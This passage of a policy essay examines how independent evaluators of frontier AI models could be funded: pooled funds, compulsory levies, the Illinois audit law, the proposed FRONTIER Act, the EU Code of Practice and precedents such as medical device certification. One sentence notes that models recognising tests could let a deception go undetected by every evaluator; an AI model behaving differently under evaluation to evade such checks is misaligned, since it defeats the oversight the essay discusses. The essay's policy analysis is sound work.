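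For now, the best arrangement is probably for evaluators to get their funding and their access from different sources. A foundation, government or pooled fund would pay the team's fixed costs and decide when to send it in. Each developer would sign an access agreement in advance, take part in drills and supply the computing. METR already accepts free credits for its investigations, so it could join without changing its rules. A developer could still refuse access when an incident happened, but it would have to break its agreement openly while a trained team was ready to start.

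## Pooling the demand of several buyers

Bundled demand means several buyers combine their orders or money, so an evaluator deals with one large customer instead of several small ones. A pool could pay for a retainer like the one above, or for ordinary evaluations of every developer that contributes.

Combining buyers makes an evaluator's income steadier. The invented evaluator from earlier breaks even at eight engagements a year and loses $8 million if it gets only four. If it depends on one developer that orders either four or twelve, with equal probability, it loses $8 million half the time. If it instead serves four developers that each independently order one or three, with equal probability, it still averages eight engagements but has that loss in only one year out of sixteen, on average.

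The real benefit would be smaller, because developers compete and often release models at around the same time. An evaluator could also get much of it by finding four clients itself. But a pool can collect a fixed contribution from each payer, even in years when that payer wants few tests, and it can take the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

### Three forms of pooling

In joint purchasing, developers negotiate a shared contract with one or more evaluators. They need no new institution for this and would have to settle the terms of access and publication only once. But the evaluator still works for the firms it tests, and a dispute with one of them could now lead it to lose them all as clients.

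A voluntary fund collects contributions from developers, foundations or governments and hires the evaluators itself. A compulsory levy works in a similar way, except that the law obliges developers to pay. The usual arrangements would be roughly these:

| | Joint purchasing | Voluntary fund | Compulsory levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the money | The developers or their purchasing agent | A nonprofit | A public body, or a nonprofit under its supervision |
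| Who chooses the evaluator | The developers together | The fund | The fund or the public body |
| Who sees the full report | The tested developer | The tested developer and anyone the fund's rules name | The tested developer and the regulator |
| Who can leave | Any developer, when the contract ends | Any payer that hasn't signed for a fixed period | No developer that the law covers |

A fund can be voluntary to join but hard to leave. Clothing brands choose whether to sign the International Accord, which pays for safety work in garment factories through sliding-scale fees. The original agreement, signed after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, ran for five years. Trade unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking it. AI developers could join a fund on similar terms.

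### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommended that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. It suggested a common industry fund as one possible safeguard. It also proposed that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. In high-stakes cases, highly rated evaluators could then be matched to developers at random, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one.

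Three months later, Anthropic hired Accenture directly, explaining that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Hiring an evaluator directly is consistent with wanting a pool later. But a developer that has worked with an evaluator it likes for five years may be less willing to let a fund choose a different one.

### The AI Assessment Fund

Anthropic's framework does not specify how a common fund would work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading AI company could pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. At 2025 spending levels, this would have been between $10 million and $50 million per company, which they compare to the audit fees of large American companies. Philanthropists could also contribute.

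An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. It would accept only assessors with a good record in red-teaming and strong security, and would keep a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. An assessor that worked with a single company would have to move on after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

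Linking contributions to spending lets the fund grow with AI development. However, some developers rent much of their computing power, and rent often counts as a running cost rather than capital spending. The formula could therefore charge a company that owns its data centres far more than an equally advanced rival. Charging a percentage of all spending on computing, averaged over three years, would be fairer and would give evaluators a steadier income.

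Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, in 2023. They launched the fund that October with a little over $10 million from themselves and several philanthropists. That sum is less than METR alone planned to spend in 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund gives grants for research, including research on evaluation, but doesn't order regular tests of Forum members' models. It can help an evaluator develop a better method, but it isn't a reliable customer. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, managed the fund at first, which Koivula and Tlaie cite as a precedent for their own scheme. The Forum has since taken over the management. A larger fund would need a charter that kept its management independent even if the first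 manager left.

### A compulsory fund with five accounts

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Uma Kalkar and three co-authors propose a compulsory fund. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed "fund administrator" in the same organization would collect the money, then choose and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and each developer's fee, which would depend on how much evaluation that developer was likely to need.

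The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned evaluations and monitoring |
| Protected reserve | Repeat evaluations, retesting and responses to incidents |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Time-limited grants for training, reusable methods and tests of evaluators' skill |
| Public reporting | Combining findings and publishing them |
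| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals, audits and performance reviews |

Kalkar and colleagues don't set percentages for the accounts. The reserve is probably the most valuable part, because neither the payers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. A developer that had received a favourable report couldn't block a second team from checking it. The reserve could also fund an incident team in a year when nobody had budgeted for an incident.

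Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan. The administrator would first judge each bid's technical quality, staff and security, and would compare prices only among bids that passed. If several passed, it would rotate the work or hold a further competition. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would oversee the assignments. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it would need documents to support the objection and couldn't pick a replacement.

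An evaluator would receive one payment when it finished collecting data, another when it delivered evidence that others could inspect, and a third when it submitted the final assessment. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it would have trouble rewarding evaluators whose conclusions it liked.

The developer and the body that qualifies evaluators would receive the full findings, as would regulators and courts where necessary. The public would get combined, anonymous findings and an assurance statement. METR already publishes much more than this about Anthropic, so evaluators under the scheme should be free to publish at least as much as they could outside it.

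The scheme also doesn't guarantee any particular evaluator several years of work. An evaluator that lost a few bids in a row could go bankrupt even if the fund had plenty of money. To prevent this, the administrator could award part of the core work through multi-year contracts with a minimum number of staff-weeks, and leave the rest open to bids. Evaluators with multi-year contracts would still rotate between developers.

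The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse for both accreditation and funding. This would be simpler to set up, but a body that had just given an evaluator a large contract might hesitate to disqualify it. Kalkar and colleagues reduce that risk by separating accreditation from funding.

### An international consortium

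An earlier paper, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), proposes bringing developers, evaluators and governments into one organisation. The consortium could assign parts of each evaluation to different groups according to their strengths. Each group would write a report and recommend approving or rejecting the model. The consortium would also certify evaluators and update its standards whenever an evaluation revealed an unexpected danger.

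The consortium might hide the evaluators' identities from the developer, so an evaluator could reject a model without risking future work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt this is realistic, because everyone in the field knows everyone else.

Under the proposal, the consortium would also set the price of each type of evaluation. For example, if too many evaluators specialised in testing for deception and none tested for long-term planning, the consortium could pay more for planning tests. This would be an advantage over separate buyers, each of which cares mostly about its own models.

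Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't settle how the consortium would be funded. Developers could pay evaluators, who would pass on part of the money as dues, or governments could subsidise the consortium. They worry that a government might threaten to cut its subsidy to influence a decision. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, offers a partial answer. Its member states contribute according to the size of their economies, but each has one vote. Some of the larger contributors have sought influence in proportion to what they pay, mostly without success.

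Members with a conflict of interest might belong to the consortium without taking part in its decisions. This would clearly apply to developers. It should probably also apply to evaluators when the consortium votes on prices, since they would otherwise be setting their own pay.

### Lessons from four existing pools

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of American listed companies. A 2002 law requires those companies to pay it an annual "accounting support fee" based on their market value. Broker-dealers now pay too, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the budget. An auditor generally can't sign a clean opinion for a company that is behind on its fee, so companies have a strong reason to pay on time. An AI levy could similarly make something developers need, such as eligibility for government contracts, depend on payment. But the fee funds only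 the overseer, and each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues go well beyond this precedent by proposing that a fund hire the evaluators.

The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee of scientists oversees the research and another reviews it, independently of the sponsors and of each other. When industry groups in the 1990s doubted two large studies that linked fine particles to early death, the Institute commissioned a new team to reanalyse the data. In 2000 the Institute reported that the original findings largely held up, a result unwelcome to the car makers. The lesson is to combine payers who want different answers. Developers and governments may not differ enough, because a government that wants to win an AI race may want a reassuring report as much as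 the developer does.

American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews of their products since 1992. Congress authorises the fees for five years at a time, so the FDA can hire reviewers with some confidence that it can keep them. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, including how quickly it should review applications, so companies influence the deadlines even though they can't choose their reviewers. A five-year AI levy should keep payers out of any similar negotiation, because they would probably ask for shorter evaluations.

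Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about what the company removes from Facebook and Instagram. Meta is the board's only funder, but it put the money into an irrevocable trust, starting with $130 million for six years, and can't take it back. A company owned by the trust holds the board members' contracts, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends one early. The board still depends on Meta to add more money, because the trust protects only the years already funded. To protect five years of a $100 million-a-year fund this way, developers would have to pay in close to $500 million at the start.

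### A fund that loses its largest payer

Most developers would probably prefer to pay each year, which could leave the fund short of money if one of them quits. Suppose a voluntary fund spends $100 million a year on five evaluators like the hypothetical one, at $20 million each, and each evaluator carries out eight engagements. Four developers contribute in proportion to their revenue, and then the largest one leaves.

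| Developer | Annual revenue | Contribution | After A leaves, if the budget stays the same | After A leaves, if contributions stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $50 million | nothing | nothing |
| B | $30 billion | $30 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| C | $15 billion | $15 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| D | $5 billion | $5 million | $10 million | $5 million |
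| Total | $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million |

B can easily afford to pay double, because the extra $30 million is only 0.1% of its revenue. But it may resent doing so while its biggest competitor pays nothing. If B left too, C and D would owe $75 million and $25 million, five times what they originally paid, and would probably give up.

The fund could shrink instead, since it no longer has to pay for testing A's models. If those models accounted for 16 of the 40 engagements, the other 24 would need three evaluators and cost $60 million, but the remaining developers contribute only $50 million. The fund would be $10 million short because A paid for half of the work but used only 40% of it.

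A cap on contributions would make the fund less dependent on A. If no developer paid more than 35% of the total, A and B would each pay $35 million, C would pay $22.5 million and D $7.5 million. When A left, the fund would lose $35 million instead of $50 million, but the two smallest developers would pay 50% more from the beginning.

A notice period seems better. If A had to give two years' notice, it would owe another $100 million, and evaluators could look for other work or shrink gradually as people left. It would be better still if contributions were fixed for five years and A had to give notice before the next period began.

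### Free riding

Even a developer that wants good evaluations might prefer its competitors to pay for them. Suppose each dollar the fund spends is worth 40 cents to each of the four developers, through better methods and greater public trust. Together they gain $1.60, so they should all contribute. But each developer gets back only 40 cents of every dollar it contributes, so each is tempted to let the others pay.

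Conditional pledges can prevent free-riding. If each developer promises a dollar on condition that all four pay, each pays a dollar and gets back $1.60, but any one of them can stop the fund from starting. If three payers are enough, no single developer can block it. The three who pay still gain 20 cents each, while the fourth receives $1.20 without paying.

The fund could also test only its members' models and give only members a statement to show to customers or insurers. This would make joining more attractive but leave non-members' models untested, and one of those might be the most dangerous. A levy avoids the problem among the companies it covers, though a developer in another country could still benefit without paying.

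### Competition law

Competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing on the prices they pay as well as the prices they charge. Small buyers can usually purchase together, because this saves money without giving them much power over suppliers. US agencies used to tell hospitals that joint purchasing was generally safe if the group bought less than 35% of a product's total sales. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, and the leading developers together would exceed that share of the market for testing advanced models anyway.

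If those developers agreed on a maximum fee, an evaluator would face the hold-up problem with almost every customer at once. Developers might also learn about each other's release dates or unfinished models while planning evaluations together.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that assigning evaluations would involve fixing prices. They suggest that regulators might require this, or that US antitrust law, which also covers nonprofits, might make an exception. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent nonprofit would help with antitrust concerns. It could receive each developer's plans separately, keep them confidential and negotiate prices without consulting the payers. Before starting, the developers could ask the US Department of Justice whether it intends to challenge the arrangement. Of the three forms, joint purchasing carries the most legal risk and a levy with terms set by law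 carries the least.

### Influence by the payers

Payers can influence a fund without speaking to an evaluator, by appointing sympathetic board members or reducing their contributions after a harsh report. Central payment was part of a reform that made environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, more accurate, but a pool whose board answers to the payers would lose some of that benefit.

The two funding proposals differ on how much influence industry should have. Koivula and Tlaie's nonprofit would actively seek input from industry and civil society. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies comment on the technical requirements for bids but not vote on who wins. The stricter rule seems better for assignments, because developers know a lot about how to test their own models and comments are enough to pass that knowledge on.

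Philanthropic funding can also create conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio followed. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and people who move between jobs. He adds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

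The Straits Times reported that several people, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties don't prove that any evaluation was biased, and METR refuses money from AI companies. But a fund could easily publish its donors' names and their holdings in AI companies, and refuse money from anyone who won't disclose this information.

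### One buyer for the whole field

A fund that bought most evaluations would also have great influence over how evaluators work. An evaluator that disagreed with the fund's approved methods would struggle to find another customer. If those methods had a flaw, such as tests that models could easily recognise, every evaluator might miss the same deception. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has supported embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

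One reply is to hire several evaluators for the same developer. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, asks developers to hire several evaluators and let them share where their conclusions differ. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see diversity and redundancy as the best protection while the science is immature. Kalkar and colleagues' reserve would pay for repeat evaluations, and their grants account would support new methods. The people reviewing the grants would be separate from those awarding the contracts.

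These measures would help, but one administrator would still control all the money. Under Kalkar and colleagues' rules, an evaluator gets paid if it follows its approved plan or can justify any changes, which gives it little reason to investigate odd results. The administrator could reduce the risk that such results go unexamined by setting aside part of each fee, perhaps 15%, for work the evaluator chooses during the engagement.

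Foundations and governments should also keep funding some evaluation outside the pool. An evaluator that got a third of its income from elsewhere could criticise the fund's methods and probably survive losing the next contract.

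## Legal requirements as a source of demand

A legislature can create customers for evaluators without anyone signing a purchase contract. If the law requires every large developer to be audited each year, evaluators as a group can count on those audits for as long as the law stands.

No single evaluator can count on a share of the audits that the law requires. Suppose eight developers must each buy one audit a year, and each picks at random among four equally good evaluators. Each evaluator gets two audits on average, but has about a 10% chance of getting none and a 27% chance of getting only one. Customers can also switch to a competitor the following year and owe the first evaluator nothing.

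A legal duty usually does not set the price either. Evaluators can charge a lot if few of them qualify, because developers have to buy from someone. If many qualify, developers can choose the cheapest or the most lenient. The quality of the work therefore depends on what else the law requires of evaluators and their reports.

### Laws that create demand and laws that only license suppliers

Most of the recent laws and bills on third-party evaluation deal with who may sell evaluations. Few make anyone buy one.

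| Measure | Status | Who must buy | Effect on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large developers, yearly from 2028 | Basic conditions for auditors |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | State designation of IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | Compulsory registration from 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Pilot only | Up to five IVOs |
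| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Large developers yearly, and the largest also every six months | Federal licences for IVOs |
| EU Code of Practice | In use since 2025, voluntary to sign | Signatories, for many new models | Required qualifications |

Illinois has the only state law that guarantees demand for third-party evaluators. The equivalent laws in California and New York don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may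 have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor has to check whether the developer complies with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework, but doesn't have to test any models. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but the law sets no minimum level of involvement. It therefore guarantees work for auditors of company practices, but only somewhat encourages developers to hire organisations that mainly test models, such as Apollo Research.

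The fine for skipping an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $2.5 million, like an engagement with the invented evaluator, a developer that cared only about money would skip the first and save $1.5 million after paying the maximum fine. Large companies will probably comply anyway, because publicly breaking a safety law would be embarrassing and the state could perhaps count the missing report as a separate violation. Illinois also charges developers a fee, but this funds the state's administration of the law, not audits.

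Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must write the rules for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028, but nobody has to hire one, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law could still produce some voluntary demand. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a cautious developer might buy one as protection.

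The companion law, AB 1405, may slightly reduce the supply of auditors. From 2029 it bars unregistered people from selling or conducting audits of compliance with state AI rules, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them only during the audit, which keeps more people available but makes it easier for a developer to hire its auditors afterwards.

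CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the two California bills. A company can easily support a law that doesn't require it to buy anything, but OpenAI also told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act that it supports that bill's requirement for independent verification.

Connecticut's pilot lets the state select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes the pilot as a way of choosing suppliers and mentions no requirement for developers to hire them. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

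### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create more demand than any other bill. One of its two requirements is a yearly compliance audit for "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the past three years. The auditor wouldn't need a federal licence.

A "very large" developer would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The IVO would judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, which is much harder than checking whether a company followed its own policy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls this assessment "ongoing" and says the IVO would have access to unredacted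 records at any time. *Key Institutional Considerations* puts the interval between assessments at six months.

The bill sets stricter quality requirements for IVOs than Illinois does. To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Developers that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation.

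These rules also make an IVO a riskier investment. The department would have to withdraw an IVO's licence when technology made its methods obsolete, which can happen within months, as METR found with its tasks. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the June 2026 draft of the bill protected IVOs from liability, but the summary of the July version doesn't list any such protection. The department could also raise the revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, which would shrink the market, but only Congress could lower them.

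It is doubtful whether the bill will pass soon. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped in September 2026 for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. *Key Institutional Considerations* still listed it as a proposal in November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

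The FRONTIER Act creates uncertainty for auditors in Illinois even if it never passes. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including third-party auditing, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of its targets. The Illinois law would also let developers comply through an equivalent federal law. An evaluator preparing for 2028 therefore can't be sure whether state or federal rules will apply.

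### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, signatories must test models that could pose systemic risks and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. The requirement applies per model rather than per year, so a developer that releases models more often has to buy more evaluations.

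A signatory can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory started looking early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The second exception stops a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it also reduces demand when evaluators are scarce. An investor in a new evaluator would prefer a rule that forced developers to compete for the evaluator's time. Illinois's audit requirement has no such exception.

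### How many engagements would the laws produce?

The estimates below depend mainly on how many developers each law covers. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as covered by the Illinois law. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI probably qualify too, and a Chinese company might, so eight seems a reasonable guess for the total. The federal bill has a much lower revenue threshold and would also cover well-funded start-ups. Suppose it covers 12 large developers, six of which are very large.

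Illinois would then produce eight audits a year. The federal bill would produce 12 audits and 12 six-monthly assessments, or 24 engagements, since very large developers need both. Adding the two totals would overstate demand, because the federal rules would largely replace the Illinois ones.

To compare this demand with present capacity, suppose an audit takes 40 staff-weeks and a federal assessment takes 100, which is roughly the time Apollo Research's team of six will spend at OpenAI over four months. One person can do about 40 weeks of such work a year.

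| Assumption | Illinois: developers and audits | Illinois: evaluators needed | Federal: large (very large) developers | Federal: engagements | Federal: evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 | 8 (4) | 16 | 28 |
| Central | 8 | 8 | 12 (6) | 24 | 42 |
| High | 12 | 12 | 16 (8) | 32 | 56 |

The Illinois law is a small source of work. The invented evaluator would break even only if it won all eight audits. Work under the federal bill would take about 42 people, about as many as METR employs in total, including people who don't do evaluations. Counting Vals AI's roughly 30 employees, Accenture's Faculty and several nonprofits, the field might have enough people, but most of them already have other work.

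Fewer still would qualify for a federal licence. The Commerce Department would have to decide whether METR's free tokens, Accenture's other business with Anthropic and Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers compromise each evaluator's independence. A licensed IVO could subcontract specialised parts of an assessment to experts at several other firms, but it would remain responsible for all their work.

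Deadlines could also cause a temporary shortage of auditors. The federal bill requires every developer already covered to hire its first auditor within a year of enactment. If developers waited and all 12 audits took place in the same three months, the audits would require about 37 auditors, three times as many as if the audits were spread across the year.

### The shortage of medical device certifiers

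The EU's medical device rules are a good test of what happens when the law requires more certification than certifiers can supply. Before a company can sell a pacemaker or a hip implant in the EU, it needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation that the manufacturer chooses and pays. In 2017, after a scandal over faulty breast implants, the EU adopted stricter rules that required more clinical evidence and made every notified body apply for a new designation.

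Europe had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s and fewer than 60 by 2017. The first designation under the EU's new medical device rules came in January 2019, almost two years after the rules were adopted. The EU postponed the rules from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic, and only about 20 bodies had a new designation when they took effect.

By October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. Certification typically took 13 to 18 months. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and the Commission expected notified bodies to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. In March 2023 the EU extended manufacturers' deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

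The shortage was worse for diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV. The new rules raised the share of these tests that needed a notified body from about 8% to about 80%, but the number of notified bodies for them fell from 22 to six by late 2021. The EU postponed the deadlines for these tests twice, and the last is now in 2029.

Supply eventually recovered, and about 50 notified bodies were designated for medical devices by 2025. The mandate seems to have attracted suppliers, but it took far longer than the three years the EU had allowed.

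AI evaluation won't have thousands of applications, so the designation delays are more relevant than the volume. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs, after which it still has to assess the applicants. The bill creates the official who would do this in a clause of its definitions section, which the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes. Even a well-staffed evaluator couldn't start assessments if that official took two years to license it.

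### Public and private evaluators

Instead of licensing private evaluators, a government could do the evaluations itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to see when governments do this. It found that public bodies are more involved when the possible harm to outsiders is severe and poorly understood, and when checking a company's claims is expensive and requires sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

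On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could, under public oversight, audit company practices and run tests that need only ordinary access to a model. The Illinois audits fit this division well, but the FRONTIER Act's assessments fit it less well because private IVOs would make some of the most sensitive judgements.

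They also estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU might need hundreds of employees for this work, as in nuclear safety. That is several times the 42 evaluators in the central estimate above. Some of the difference may arise because they have a broader role in mind, and they call their figures rough approximations. They didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes worked well, so the comparison shows what governments usually do, which isn't necessarily what governments should do.

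Even if private firms do the assessments, officials need expertise to tell a good IVO from a bad one. But any researchers the Commerce Department hired to license IVOs would not be available to work for the IVOs.

### Is a fixed date enough?

Supporters of mandates argue that if the law sets a firm date, investors will fund the evaluators. Fathom, which helped draft the FRONTIER Act, wants several licensed verifiers to compete and improve their methods. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital". A mandate also costs the government much less than buying the evaluations, and the government doesn't have to guess which evaluators will do well.

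An Illinois law has made such an investment easier to plan. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that file. Evaluators should therefore know a year in advance roughly how many customers the law has created.

The list may also show them how small the market is. At $2.5 million each, eight audits are worth $20 million a year, half of what Vals AI raised in a single funding round. A new evaluator that hired eight people a year early, at $500,000 each, would spend $4 million before its first audit. If it won two audits a year and earned $2 million from each after direct costs, it would just cover its payroll and never recover the initial $4 million. If Congress postponed the mandate by a year, the evaluator would lose another $4 million.

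This favours large firms such as Accenture, which have other work for their staff in the meantime. That may be acceptable for Illinois, because only some of the people on a compliance audit need to understand AI safety.

A date is less likely to be enough for the federal assessments, because they need experienced evaluators, and evaluators don't gain experience while waiting for a law to take effect. European manufacturers had years of warning, yet many put off applying under the new rules because their old certificates were still valid. Some notified bodies later said they had spare capacity. Each postponement also rewarded the manufacturers that had waited and left the notified bodies that had hired early with less work than they had planned for.

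Earlier purchases would have helped with that part of the problem, though they couldn't have sped up the designations. For AI, developers could buy trial audits before the law requires them. If each of the eight developers covered in Illinois bought a half-sized audit in 2027, the audits would take 160 staff-weeks, enough to keep four people busy for a year. At $15,000 per staff-week, this would cost $2.4 million, or $300,000 per developer. The embedded pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic already do something similar for the harder federal work, although neither company has to continue them.

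Buying early risks training evaluators for the wrong rules. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing draft requirements before the trial audits begin and accepting a good trial audit as evidence in a licence application. The trials would also show how long an audit takes, so legislators could choose a start date they were less likely to have to postpone.

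## When the tested firm pays the evaluator

The Illinois law lets developers choose their own auditors and pay them, much as companies do for financial audits. The argument against this has four premises:

1. The firm chooses the evaluator and pays it.
2. The firm prefers a mild report.
3. The evaluator wants more work from the firm.
4. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the report is accurate.

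If all four are true, reports will tend to lean towards the firm.

An evaluator can favour the firm that pays it without lying. It might write that it found no evidence of a problem it barely looked for, or it might be biased without meaning to be. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that they worked for a different company that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts. No real fee was at stake, so imagining that the company was their client was apparently enough to change their judgement.

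The incentive to soften a report can be large. Suppose the invented evaluator does eight engagements a year, two of them for one developer, and each contributes $2 million towards its fixed costs. Over five years, that developer is worth $20 million to the evaluator and its other clients are worth $60 million. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the developer by 20 percentage points, softening it is worth 20% of $20 million, or $4 million. If someone exposes the softened report, the evaluator might lose all its clients, worth $80 million. Softening is therefore profitable if the chance of exposure is below 5%.

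### Do the premises hold for AI?

The first premise is only partly true. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it, whereas METR refuses fees for its risk assessments. But developers also decide which unpaid evaluators to invite, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that developers control the terms whether or not they pay. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls evaluators under contract "second-party" and keeps "third-party" for independent researchers, which excludes many of the evaluators that the field calls third-party.

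The second premise is truer of public reports than of private ones. If a model could help criminals break into banks, its developer would want to learn this from an evaluator before it happened. But the developer may want the public report to be milder than the private one, so any bias is most likely to show in what the evaluator publishes. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is meant to prevent this. According to Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule will be hard to enforce, because the evidence behind an unfavourable finding is often confidential. Apollo can at least explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

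The third premise is true even of evaluators that take no money, because they want access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this may put implicit pressure on them to avoid findings that could end that access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". For METR, which has plenty of donations but can't buy access anywhere else, access is probably a stronger reason to be lenient than money.

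The fourth premise seems mostly true. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the public sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluator was. Other researchers can usefully check a result by retesting a model once it is public, but they can't retest models that a developer uses only internally. If a second team gets a worse result, the first can blame a difference in harnesses, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a mistake was honest or convenient.

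### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence about payment comes from a two-year randomised trial involving factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat already required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors measured the pollutants in a plant's smoke and waste water and reported them to the regulator. The economists randomly assigned 233 of 473 such plants to a new system, while the other 240 continued as before.

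| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Repeat measurements | Not a routine part of audits | A second team rechecked a random sample of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

The researchers also sent the second team to some plants under the old system, so that they could compare the accuracy of the two.

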